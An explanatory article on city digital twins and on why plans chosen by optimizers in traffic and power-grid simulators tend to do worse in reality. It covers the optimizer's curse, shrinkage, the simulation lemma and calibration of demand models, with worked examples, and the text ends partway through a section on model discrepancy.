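# Optimizers running on simulated cities and the gap between the twin and the real city

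## What is a city's digital twin, and how does an optimizer use it?

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that its operators keep up to date with data from that system. Cities and utilities build twins of roads, power grids and whole districts so that they can test a decision, such as a new signal timing, a lower speed limit or a closed tunnel, before carrying it out. Increasingly, they leave the testing to an optimizer, a program that runs the model many thousands of times with a different plan each time and returns the plan that scored best. The part of the twin that the optimizer runs is the simulator, which computes what would happen next under a given action. A plan that scores best in the simulator can do much worse in the city, and how much worse depends on what the twin contains and how the optimizer uses it.

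### Models, shadows and twins

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, according to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). Engineers there wanted a simulation of one particular vehicle that sensor readings would keep in step with the craft in flight. The Academies define a digital twin broadly enough to include a city, as a virtual counterpart of a natural, engineered or social system that takes in data from the real one, can make predictions, and informs decisions, with information flowing both ways.

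A stricter vocabulary classifies systems by which of those data links are automatic. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) used it to sort the factory literature in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*. A digital model has no automatic link, so people enter the measurements and carry the results back. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's design file. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back, like the speed and mileage on a modern dashboard. In a full digital twin, data also flows automatically from the computer to the real thing, so a change in one produces a change in the other. Kritzinger and colleagues found few full twins in the literature, while models and shadows were more common.

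Most "city twins" fall short of the strict definition too. In *Mapping Urban Digital Twins Across Regions*, Hiller, Mansour and colleagues (2026) graded 99 of them in Europe, North America and Asia. Fifteen reported a two-way link, 39 only took in live data, and the other 45 did neither. None ran without people, and 56 were not yet in regular operation. The sample is weighted heavily toward Germany, and the researchers graded most platforms from published descriptions without seeing them. Project websites rarely understate what a platform can do, so the true number with a two-way link may be lower than fifteen, although Hiller and colleagues chose the lower grade wherever a description was ambiguous.

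Recent projects fit the pattern. In August 2026 the Catalan government announced a €7.1 million twin of 326 kilometres of roads around Barcelona (Ara, *The Government promotes a digital twin of the highway network in Barcelona*, 2026). It will draw on traffic counters, cameras, phones and connected cars, and officials will use it to simulate an accident or bad weather before they choose a response (Watea, *Generalitat Launches Digital Twin for Barcelona's Roads*, 2026). As announced, the project is a shadow, because data flow in and people act on the forecasts. Another shadow is the platform that Jostmann, Hu and colleagues built for Kista, a district of Stockholm (*Digital twin for urban car traffic emission*, 2026). It turns traffic-camera data into estimates of emissions and of where trips begin and end. They call it a first step towards a fully validated system. Validation means testing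 whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, on data that nobody used to tune it. Lack of validation is a common complaint. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a review, lists it among the problems of urban twins and attributes it to the complexity of cities.

*The Urban Model Platform* (Herzog, Degkwitz and Verma, 2025) reports that some scholars doubt a single two-way twin of a whole city is possible. Since the beginning of 2025, Hamburg has instead run a platform that connects separate models from different owners, so that officials can compare scenarios across them. Hamburg is also among the fifteen cities that report a two-way link, so one city's "twin" can include quite different kinds of parts.

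The looser definition of a digital twin, a model kept current with data, is more useful than the strict one for judging whether a plan found in the model will work in the street. The National Academies allow the return flow from the model to the city to pass through people. An error in the model can reach the street through either an automatic connection or a traffic engineer, though the engineer has a chance to refuse the plan.

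### What a traffic simulator contains

The simulators that matter most for signal control are microscopic, which means they simulate each vehicle's movement separately. A typical one is SUMO, a widely used open-source program. It needs a description of who travels where, what the roads are like, and how one driver follows another.

Demand usually comes as a table. Each row is a district where trips start, each column is a district where they end, and each cell holds the number of vehicles that make the trip in a given period, say 140 cars from the station district to the hospital district between eight and nine. SUMO's *Importing O/D Matrices* documents a converter that splits the table into individual trips that start and end on particular roads. Without such a table, SUMO can build demand from population statistics, or from the percentages of drivers who turn left, turn right or go straight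 at each junction. Roadside counters record passing cars but don't record where they are going, so modellers generally have to infer the table.

The road network holds the lanes, junctions, speed limits, signals and right-of-way rules. A routing program then assigns each trip a route through the network. The simplest method picks the shortest route. A more complex method simulates the traffic repeatedly and lets drivers switch to quicker routes between runs, until few of them could save time by switching.

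The rule for following another car does the rest. At every time step SUMO computes a safe speed for each vehicle from the vehicle ahead and the right-of-way rules, and its default rule caps the braking that a passenger car should need at 4.5 metres per second squared. Simulated drivers with ordinary settings therefore avoid collisions by construction. Other rules produce an acceleration directly. In the one behind *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, the inputs are the driver's own speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the speed difference Δv, positive when the driver is closing in. The standard form is:

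dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²], where D = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed v₀. In traffic, D is the gap the driver wants, and the car brakes harder the further the real gap s falls below it. The remaining parameters describe driving style: a is the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable rate of braking, s₀ the gap at a standstill and T the time the driver likes to keep behind the car in front. Changing lanes needs a separate rule. Calibration means adjusting parameters like these until the simulator's output matches measured traffic, but a good match is only limited evidence about the city.

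### What a grid simulator contains

A grid simulator works with equations in place of drivers. One set describes the grid in a steady condition. At every node i, which may be a power station, a substation or a group of customers, the power put in must equal the power that leaves along the lines:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

V is the voltage at a node, θ is the angle that describes the timing of its alternating-current wave relative to the rest of the grid, and G and B are electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, the part that flows back and forth and supports the voltage. The simulator looks for voltages and angles that satisfy all the equations together. These values show whether a proposed setting would overload a line or push the voltage out of its permitted range.

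The steady equations give no hint of what happens in the seconds after a power station trips. For that the simulator needs equations of motion. The simplest gives the rate at which the grid's frequency changes:

df/dt = f₀ × (generation − demand) / 2H

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, generation and demand are fractions of the system's capacity, and H, in seconds, measures how much energy the spinning machines store. If a 50-hertz grid with H = 5 suddenly loses generation worth a tenth of its capacity, the frequency starts to fall by 0.5 hertz per second. If H is really 2.5, it falls by 1 hertz per second and the reserves have half as long to respond. Other equations describe how generators, batteries and solar inverters react to the fall. An optimizer that checks only the steady equations can choose a setting that works in normal operation but fails when something breaks.

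### One junction as a decision problem

Optimizers need the problem in a standard form, which a single junction with traffic lights can illustrate. A north–south road crosses an east–west road, and every six seconds a controller either keeps the light green for the same road or switches it to the other.

The state is everything about the junction that affects what happens next: each vehicle's position, speed and next turn, which road has a green light, and how long it has been green. The observation is the part of the state that the controller's sensors detect. If a camera covers only the first eight cars, queues of twelve and twenty give the same reading. The action is the controller's choice to keep the current light or switch it. The transition is the change from one state to the next under that action, and it is partly random because the next car's arrival can't be predicted exactly.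 The reward is the number the optimizer tries to maximize, such as minus the number of cars waiting. A policy is a rule that maps each observation to an action.

Optimizers maximize the sum of rewards over a long stretch, usually with slightly less weight on later ones, because a policy that considers only the next step can leave a queue growing forever. Suppose one car arrives on each road in every six-second step, a green road discharges up to three cars per step, and a switch takes a whole step while the junction clears. North–south has the green and no queue, and twelve cars wait on the east–west road. After one step, 13 cars are waiting if the controller keeps the green where it is and 14 if it switches. A policy that considers only the next step therefore keeps the green, and does the same at every later step, while the east–west queue grows without end. Over three steps, though, the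 totals are 42 for keeping (13, 14 and 15) and 39 for switching (14, 13 and 12), so switching is better.

In the twin, the simulator estimates the transition that traffic produces in the street. A policy π collects an average total reward of J(π) at the real junction and Ĵ(π) in the simulator. The optimizer picks the policy with the highest Ĵ, but the city gets that policy's J. The difference between the two is the sim-to-real gap. It can be hard to measure because the simulator counts every waiting car, while the real junction's camera counts only eight.

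### Ways of searching

The simplest method is to write down a few plans, simulate each and compare the results. *TrafficTwin*, a tool from the Machine Learning Group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, runs four signal programs for one crossing in the Belgian city of Namur over the same simulated day and measures the time each vehicle loses. The tool uses SUMO, according to Eclipse OpenMobility's *TrafficTwin* (2025). Users set up a scenario and run it, so despite its name the tool looks more like a digital model than a twin. With four plans, a person can watch every run and examine why the best one won. But ten junctions with ten candidate timings each have ten billion combinations, which is too many to check this way. A search algorithm has to create new candidates from the best ones so far, and nobody looks at most of the plans it tries.

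Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for a policy instead of a fixed plan. The learner starts with more or less random actions. After each action, the simulator returns the next state and a reward, and the learner shifts towards actions that led to high total rewards. In one common version, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. Training pulls that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the best total from the next state s′, and γ is a weight slightly below one. A million six-second decisions would take 69 days at a real junction, with very poorly controlled traffic on many of those days, so training happens almost entirely in simulators.

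Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FutureLight*, describe the usual setup for traffic signals, in which a microscopic simulator supplies the traffic state, the learner chooses which movements get a green light, and average travel time is a typical measure of success. They add a second, coarser simulator that uses vehicles' planned routes to forecast the traffic just ahead, and they report training more than thirty times faster. The drawback is that a policy of this kind depends on simulators for both its experience and its forecasts.

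Model predictive control searches for the best actions while the system is running. At each step, the controller measures the queues, simulates the next minute or so under many possible sequences of actions, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Six seconds later, it repeats the process. For the junction, looking a minute ahead involves ten keep-or-switch choices, which make 1,024 possible sequences, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The National Academies count this method among the forerunners of the digital twin because it already joined a model and live data in a loop.

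The methods use the model at different times. An RL policy absorbs the simulator's errors during training and keeps them until someone retrains it. Model predictive control starts from a new measurement at every step but still predicts with the same model. If rain cuts the discharge from three cars per step to two, the controller will keep planning for three, and the leftover cars will show up in its next measurement.

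### Planning and control

That chance to find the leftover cars separates control from planning. In control, the same choice recurs, so a later decision can make up for an earlier one, while a planning choice is made once. For Namur's plan to pedestrianise part of its centre, for example, the Brussels group compared the road layout intended for 2028 with the 2023 network over a full simulated day that included 1,800 bus movements. If drivers respond differently from the simulated ones, the city will learn of it after the streets have changed. A fixed signal timing that stays in place for years is also a plan, even though it runs on a traffic light.

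The junction controller makes 14,400 decisions a day, far more than anyone could review, and feedback corrects only the problems its sensors detect. If the queue extends beyond the camera's view, or the harm falls on pedestrians whom no detector counts, the controller can repeat the same mistake all day.

A bad result in either setting may come from misspecification, simulator exploitation, or drift. Misspecification is an error in the model's structure that no choice of parameters can fix, such as a driver rule that doesn't account for double-parked vans. In simulator exploitation, the optimizer scores well by using a fault or omission in the simulator that has no counterpart in the real city. Drift occurs when the model's error grows as the city changes, which is one reason the National Academies expect that a twin may need continual validation.

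## Why do an optimizer's predicted gains exceed the real ones?

The plan an optimizer picks will tend to do worse in the city than the simulator predicted, even if the simulator's estimates are unbiased, meaning that its errors for any given plan average out to zero. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, showed this in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). They named the effect and traced it to picking the highest estimate.

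Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) recounts classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. The bidder who most overestimates the jar's value tends to win it, much as an optimizer tends to pick a plan whose score is too high.

### How selection biases the forecast

The proof is short. As before, J(π) is what a plan or policy π achieves in the city, and Ĵ(π) is its score in the simulator. Call the truly best plan π* and the plan with the highest score π̂. The score of π̂ is at least as high as the score of π*, because the optimizer took the highest. The score of π* is right on average, because the simulator's errors played no part in deciding which plan is truly best. And no plan achieves more in the city than π*. Writing E for the average over the errors the simulator might have had:

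E[Ĵ(π̂)] ≥ E[Ĵ(π*)] = J(π*) ≥ E[J(π̂)]

On average, the winning plan's predicted score is therefore at least as high as the score it achieves in the real city. The two averages are equal only if prediction errors never cause another plan to score higher than the one that is actually best.

Smith and Winkler's example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the results for options whose true values differ. If each option is one unit better than the next, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and can expect a disappointment of 0.54. With three units between them, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because it measured the gap between the winning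 estimate and the best option's true value, which leaves out the loss when the analyst picks a worse option.

The curse is mild when one option stands out and severe when many are close together. Optimizers tend to produce the severe case, because a search that refines its best candidates ends up comparing many options of nearly equal value.

Selection can also inflate the predicted gain of a single plan, if the city adopts the plan only when the simulator shows a gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper about language models that revise themselves, calculates this effect for one harmful change. In an equivalent traffic example, a plan worsens drivers' travel time by 1 point, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan passes only if the error exceeds 1 point in its favour, and among the cases that pass, the error averages 1.53 points.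 On average, the council therefore expects a gain of about half a point from a plan that makes travel time 1 point worse. A similar selection occurs when only real building projects with promising forecasts win funding.

### Two hundred signal plans

In an invented example, a city compares 200 signal plans. Their true savings in travel time have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so half of them would make traffic worse. The simulator adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points.

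Variances of independent quantities add, so the predicted savings have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's predicted saving is about 13.7 points.

To find how much of that is real, compare the variances. True differences between plans account for 9/25 of the spread in the predictions, and the rest is error. For a plan with predicted saving y, the expected true saving is:

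E[true saving | y] = 9 / (9 + 16) × y = 0.36y

That gives 4.9 points for the winner. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average of the group. The correction grows with the noise in the measurement, from almost nothing for a precisely measured option to almost the full distance to the average for a noisy one. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to choosing between instructions for a language model.

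Choosing a plan with the simulator is still better than choosing one at random. A random plan saves nothing on average, the plan the simulator ranks highest saves 4.9 points, and a perfect simulator would have found one that saves 8.2. The error is mainly in the forecast, so a council that budgets for the predicted 13.7 points will be badly disappointed even though the plan was a good choice.

More candidates raise both numbers, but the predicted saving rises faster.

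| Plans compared | Predicted saving of the winner | Its expected true saving | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 |

The table probably exaggerates the growth for a real search, because it treats every plan's error as independent. Two timings that differ by one second share most of their error, so a million similar plans behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. An error that all plans share, such as too much traffic on every road, may shift all the scores without changing their ranking.

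The factor 0.36 is a simple case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. The 9 and the 16 are hard to know, but a city could estimate them by comparing the predicted and measured effects of past plans, if it has kept both. When every plan has the same error size, the correction lowers all the predictions in proportion, so the winner stays the same. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast for the winner or the best choice among the options.

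### When some plans have larger errors

The optimizer makes worse choices when the simulator's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 100 of the 200 plans resemble timings the city has used, so the simulator's error for them has a standard deviation of just 1 point. The other 100 are unusual, and their error has a standard deviation of 8 points. True savings have the same spread in both groups.

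The best prediction averages 7.9 points among the familiar plans, of which 7.1 are real, and 21.4 points among the unusual ones, of which 2.6 are real. An optimizer choosing from all 200 plans will almost always pick an unusual one and gain an average of 2.6 points, compared with 7.1 if the city had left the unusual plans out. Including them made the result worse, although the simulator's predictions were unbiased for every plan. Shrinkage would correct the choice here, because it multiplies the predictions for familiar plans by 0.90 and those for unusual plans by 0.12.

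School rankings show the same pattern in real data. Small schools have noisier average scores, and six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% in the state, four times the number expected from their share of schools, according to *Decision System Engineering*.

### Why small errors add up over time

The examples so far give each plan one error. A signal policy makes a long series of decisions, and the simulator has to predict the result of each from the state that it predicted for the one before. A basic result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far the total can go wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version for rewards between 0 and 1:

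|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states, and half of it is the largest share of probability the simulator puts on the wrong next states. γ is the weight on later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ), called the horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. At the junction with a decision every six seconds, the horizon is ten steps (one minute) when γ = 0.9 and a hundred steps (ten minutes) when γ = 0.99.

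The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon, but the transition term grows with its square. This is because a wrong reward affects only one entry in the sum, while a wrong transition puts the simulated traffic in a different state from the real traffic, and every later prediction starts from that state. With a longer horizon, there are more chances for a transition error and more steps for each error to affect.

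Lobel and Parr follow this by tracking the overlap between the simulated and the real probabilities. If the simulator misplaces 1% at every step, at least 99% still coincides after one step, but the guaranteed overlap drops to 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. They derive a tighter limit from this:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

If the rewards are exact and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the score can be wrong by at most 8% of the largest possible total when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and by half of it when γ is 0.99. For γ = 0.99, the older formula allows an error of 99%, which is almost no guarantee, because it adds error for newly misplaced probability at every step, even after most of the probability has already been misplaced.

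These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr reach the limit with an artificial system in which a simulation that once enters a bad state never leaves it. At a junction, a queue that exists only in the simulator will usually clear after a few signal cycles, which ends the error it caused. Gridlock is closer to the worst case because a jam that blocks other junctions can last for hours.

### Why the bound must hold for every policy

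A city can test its simulator by comparing simulated delays with measured ones under its current signal timings. A match is evidence that the simulator is accurate for those timings, which weren't chosen for their score in the simulator. The optimizer will select different timings, partly because the simulator's errors make them look better than they are. No one knows in advance which timings it will select, so a useful guarantee of the simulator's accuracy has to cover all the options.

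The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's score in a model can be from its real score, and Lobel and Parr use it to bound how much is lost by optimizing in the wrong model. Suppose no policy's score is off by more than 2 points. The best policy may score 2 points too low and the chosen one 2 points too high, so the chosen one can be up to 4 points worse in reality, twice the error limit for a single policy. Checking only one of the two policies would not guarantee this, because the other's score could be off by any amount.

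Even a model with small errors can rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers systems with finitely many states and actions, in which policies can vary the probability of each action continuously. It proves that the model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all equal. The possible size of the error grows with the planning horizon, which is longer when the discount factor γ is closer to 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. By the paper's rule of thumb, the two policies can be out of order by up to 100δ in total reward when γ = 0.9, and by up to 10,000δ when γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.001, that is 0.1 out of a possible 10 in the first case and 10 out of a possible 100 in the second. The theorem does not establish how often an optimizer encounters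 such a pair, and the rule of thumb overstates the worst inversion.

### Why the search leaves the data

In practice nobody can measure the lemma's ε_T, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, and traffic counters record only what happened under the timings the city has tried. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's error on the collected data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. An optimizer has to change the old policy to improve on it, and the guarantee weakens as the change gets larger.

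An optimizer also tends to move too far from what the city has already tried. The simulator's errors are larger where data are thin, which pushes its highest scores there further up. Suppose a city has only ever used green phases of 20 to 60 seconds, and the optimizer proposes 110. The simulated pedestrians on the side road wait as long as they have to, because the calibration data don't show when real ones start crossing on red. The plan scores well because the simulator omits its main drawback, which is that people will cross on red.

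Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of methods that search for better designs using only past data. Optimizers exploit a model's errors in regions its training data do not cover, where its estimates are misleadingly high. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) calls this the key difficulty of the field, because the best designs may lie where the data are sparse. Some methods therefore subtract a penalty from the model's estimates wherever they are uncertain.

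*Investigating performance of neural networks and gradient boosting models* (2018) measured a mild case of this gap in traffic signal control. It trained fast statistical models to imitate a slow microscopic simulator, then searched those models for good signal settings with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far. The simulator stood in for the city, so the researchers could check every answer. The models were off by about 1.7 to 2% on average. The settings in the training data had an average score of about 48,900, where lower is better, and the search found settings that the models scored at 32,000 to 33,000. The models' error on these optimized settings was usually larger than their average error, but the settings were still much better than random ones, as in the example with 200 plans. This is encouraging for optimizers with a good model, though a simulator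 is far easier to imitate than a city.

### Measurements in reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers have a measure for this bias. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) consider a policy trained on several versions of a simulator, each with masses, friction and delays drawn at random from a range. They define the simulation optimization bias as the average score of the best policy on those versions, minus the best score that any policy could achieve over the whole range. They prove that this bias is never negative and that it shrinks or stays the same as the number of versions rises.

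Their example is a person in a catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus, and can only control how far the spring is stretched. When the stretch is chosen by simulating 30 random samples of the planet, the predicted height is about 0.91 metres lower than even the ideal setting would achieve. This difference is the simulation bias. The full gap between predicted and real height is larger, because the chosen setting also performs worse than the ideal one.

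They also tried policies on two real devices, a plate that keeps a ball at its centre and a cart that keeps a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator, with the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. This gap combines the effect of selection with errors in the model, and the trials can't separate the two.

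More recent measurements vary widely. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with received rewards for several planners on a simulated goal-reaching task. Every planner predicted too high a reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning ten steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at thirty. This increase with the horizon fits the simulation lemma. The overall size of the errors is weaker evidence for the optimizer's curse, because the planners used a value estimate deliberately fitted high, and planners with quite different search methods overestimated by about the same amount.

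*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small difference between predicted and actual rewards when its controller swung up a simulated two-link pendulum. According to the paper, this was probably because the controller looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so errors had little time to build up. Model predictive control at a junction has the same advantage.

Selecting the option with the highest forecast biases that forecast upwards, but other errors can outweigh the bias. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested rules for deciding who should receive a limited treatment, and estimated the value of each optimized rule from the data used to choose it. The estimate was 23.6% too high on an artificial dataset and 6.9% too high on another, but slightly too low on two more.

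### What more simulation runs can and cannot remove

Running each plan more times in the simulator reduces only part of the error. The simulator draws random arrivals, so two runs of the same plan give different delays, but the average settles down over many runs. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) separates this noise from the error in the simulator's inputs, such as arrival rates estimated from a few weeks of counts. Reducing the input error takes more data from the real system, and *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) treats the choice between collecting more data and running more simulations as an optimization problem.

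In the earlier example of 200 signal plans, the errors had a variance of 16. If 7 of that came from randomness between runs and 9 from the model, unlimited runs would lower the winner's predicted saving from 13.7 to 11.7 points and raise its expected true saving from 4.9 to 5.8. The prediction would still be about twice the true saving, but with a very narrow margin of error. Training on more versions of the simulator has a similar limit. It reduces the bias that Muratore and colleagues describe for the range of versions the modellers chose, and the real city may lie outside that range.

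Even unlimited real data of the usual kind can't fix a misspecified model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a simple example, adapted here to traffic. Let t be the share of green time that a main road receives. The benefit rises in proportion to t until t = 0.99, then drops to zero at t = 1, where the side road never gets a green light. The modellers have perfect measurements for every value of t, but they fit a straight line through zero. The line fits well, with a typical error below 6% of the maximum benefit. The optimizer picks t = 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum and the real benefit is zero. Fresh data would produce the same line, so checking the forecast against a second model built in the same way would not reveal the error.

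Bastani and colleagues then tested the problem at a realistic scale. They simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations and set the odds of employment so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method, which uses a predictive model both to choose placements and to evaluate them, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75%, and the usual method could have produced estimates of that size even if there had been no gains. The published gains may still be real, and one of those research teams has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues sampled from the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a model, and 35 used the same model that had produced the policy.

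A misspecified model can also reverse the ranking of the options. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example in which an action a changes the system by a − a³, but the twin models the effect as a straight line. The data run from −1.5 to 1.5, and over that range the cubic term dominates, so the best-fitting line slopes downwards. The true curve slopes upwards between the three available options, −0.58, 0 and 0.58, so the twin ranks the worst one first. Amad and van der Schaar also trained twins both to match the data and to rank policies correctly, and compared them with ordinary twins on six simulated control tasks. These twins fitted the data 17% worse on average, but the loss from choosing the wrong policy fell by 54%.

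## How can a model that fits the data be wrong about the city?

A simulator can match every traffic counter in a city and still wrongly predict the effects of a new plan. Counts are totals, and many combinations of trips, driving habits and obstructions produce the same totals. Calibration finds a combination that fits the counts, but it may not be the one that exists in the real city.

### Kinds of model error

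In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), the statistician Tony O'Hagan attributes the difference between a simulator and reality to wrong inputs, including parameters, and to wrong structure. For traffic models, it helps to divide these errors further because different errors need different repairs.

A parameter error is a wrong number in a suitable rule. At the junction described earlier, three cars get through in six seconds of green, or one every two seconds. If the simulated drivers follow each other half a second too closely, four cars get through, so every green phase lets through a third more cars in the simulator than on the street. Better measurements of real drivers would correct this.

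An input error is wrong data fed to correct rules, such as a demand table compiled before a hospital opened. Misspecification is an error in the rules. For example, many demand models use one number for how much distance discourages trips. If people in districts with many cars mind distance less than people elsewhere, no value of that number suits the whole city.

A simulator may also lack whole parts of the street, such as pedestrians, illegally parked vans or roadworks. This is misspecification too, but a statistician can't repair it from the counts alone, because someone has to observe the street to find out what is missing.

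When a simulator leaves something out, calibration often hides the omission by shifting a parameter. Suppose vans parked near the stop line cut the real discharge from one car every two seconds to one every three. The simulator has no vans, so calibration slows its drivers until the queues match. The simulator may then predict the effect of a longer green quite well. But it would predict no benefit from towing the vans away, while the real discharge would rise by half.

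### Why traffic counts do not fix demand

Two entrances A and B and two exits C and D each carry 100 vehicles. Let x be the number that go from A to C. The counts then determine everything except x:

| | To C | To D | Count at entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | x | 100 − x | 100 |
| From B | 100 − x | x | 100 |
| Count at exit | 100 | 100 | |

The four counts are the same whether 0 drivers, 100 drivers or any number in between turn from A to C. If the city bans that turn, 100 drivers need another route if all of A's traffic goes to C, but none do if it all goes to D. A simulator calibrated to the counts could have either traffic pattern, so it could be wrong about how many drivers the ban affects.

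The problem gets worse as the number of entrances and exits grows. With n entrances and m exits there are nm trip counts to find, and the totals leave (n − 1)(m − 1) of them undetermined, which is 361 for twenty entrances and twenty exits. Counters on the roads in between help, but there are never enough. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Origin-destination travel demand estimation*, note that often infinitely many demand tables would fit the traffic data equally well.

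In the small example, turning counts can determine x if all four roads meet at one junction, because an observer can count the vehicles turning from A to C. The other three numbers then follow. If A and B instead merge into a shared road that later splits towards C and D, the turning counts at the two junctions are again 100 each, and x remains unknown. To measure it, an observer would have to recognise the same vehicle at both ends of the shared road.

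Number-plate readers, electronic tags and phones make that possible for some vehicles. If a tracking system follows ten of A's 100 vehicles and seven go to C, the estimate of x is 70, give or take about 14, provided the ten are a random sample. Having a random sample matters more than the margin of error, and tracked vehicles may not be one. For example, navigation users may be mostly commuters, and commuters may prefer C.

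Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, start from a sample of trips between motorway ramps and multiply all of it by one factor per hour, chosen so that a simple traffic model reproduces measured travel times. They state that this assumes the sample covers every pair of ramps equally well. They then checked the result against road counters they hadn't used. The typical error was 39% of the average count in Los Angeles and 29% in San Diego, compared with about 110% for the unscaled sample. In the Los Angeles evening peak it reached 60%. *Automatic Calibration of Mesoscopic Traffic Simulation Using Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) reports that uniform scaling worked badly on a network in Birmingham, where the simulator could load only 72% of the scaled-up trips. It could load all of them once the researchers estimated the flows across the network.

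### A closer fit with worse demand

Nobody knows the true demand table for a real city, so nobody can measure how far a calibrated table is from it. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts*, therefore invented the demand. They sent artificial trips through the road networks of eastern Massachusetts and Chicago, recorded noisy counts on some of the roads, and gave those counts and a rough starting estimate to three calibration methods. One adjusts five coefficients of a model that computes trips from variables such as population, car availability and distance. Another adjusts a factor for each origin and each destination. The most flexible adjusts every cell of the table separately, with 5,402 cells in Massachusetts and 149,382 in Chicago.

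Of the three methods, the cell-by-cell method matched the counts most closely in 65 of 66 conditions, but in 45 of them it recovered the demand table least accurately. In Massachusetts, with counts on 26 roads and demand that followed the five-coefficient model, its typical count error was 1%, against 5.7% for the five-coefficient method. Yet its table overlapped with the true one by only 84%, barely more than the starting table's 83%, while the five-coefficient method's table overlapped by 96%. With thousands of cells and only 26 counts, some small change to the table will nearly always make the counts match, and there is little reason to expect that change to be the right one.

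This test favours the simple model, because the artificial travellers followed its rules and its starting values were scattered around the true ones. Li and colleagues also tested versions in which each origin had its own sensitivity to distance and some pairs of districts attracted more trips than the model allows. In the strongest version on the Chicago network, both flexible methods came closer to the true demand than the simple model did, but the better one's estimate still overlapped with the true demand by only 62%.

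Calibration cut the simple model's count error by a third but moved its demand table further from the truth. The loss was small, about three percentage points of overlap, and it was the same with counts on 10% and on 20% of the roads. The coefficients had shifted to compensate for travel habits that the model couldn't represent, and more counts only pushed them in the same direction.

Checking the model against held-back counters doesn't fully solve this. In the same Chicago condition, the five-coefficient model predicted traffic on the held-back roads better than the origin-and-destination factors did, but recovered the demand less well. Li and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence, such as travel surveys and observations of where trips start and end.

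### The missing term

Statisticians have a standard way to write down the possibility that the simulator is wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a framework whose usual form today is:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement, x is the conditions for that measurement, such as the hour and the signal plan, and η(x, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ. The noise ε varies from one measurement to the next. The model discrepancy δ(x) is the error that remains under conditions x even with the best parameters and perfect instruments. The original also multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown scale factor, but most later work drops it, according to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*.

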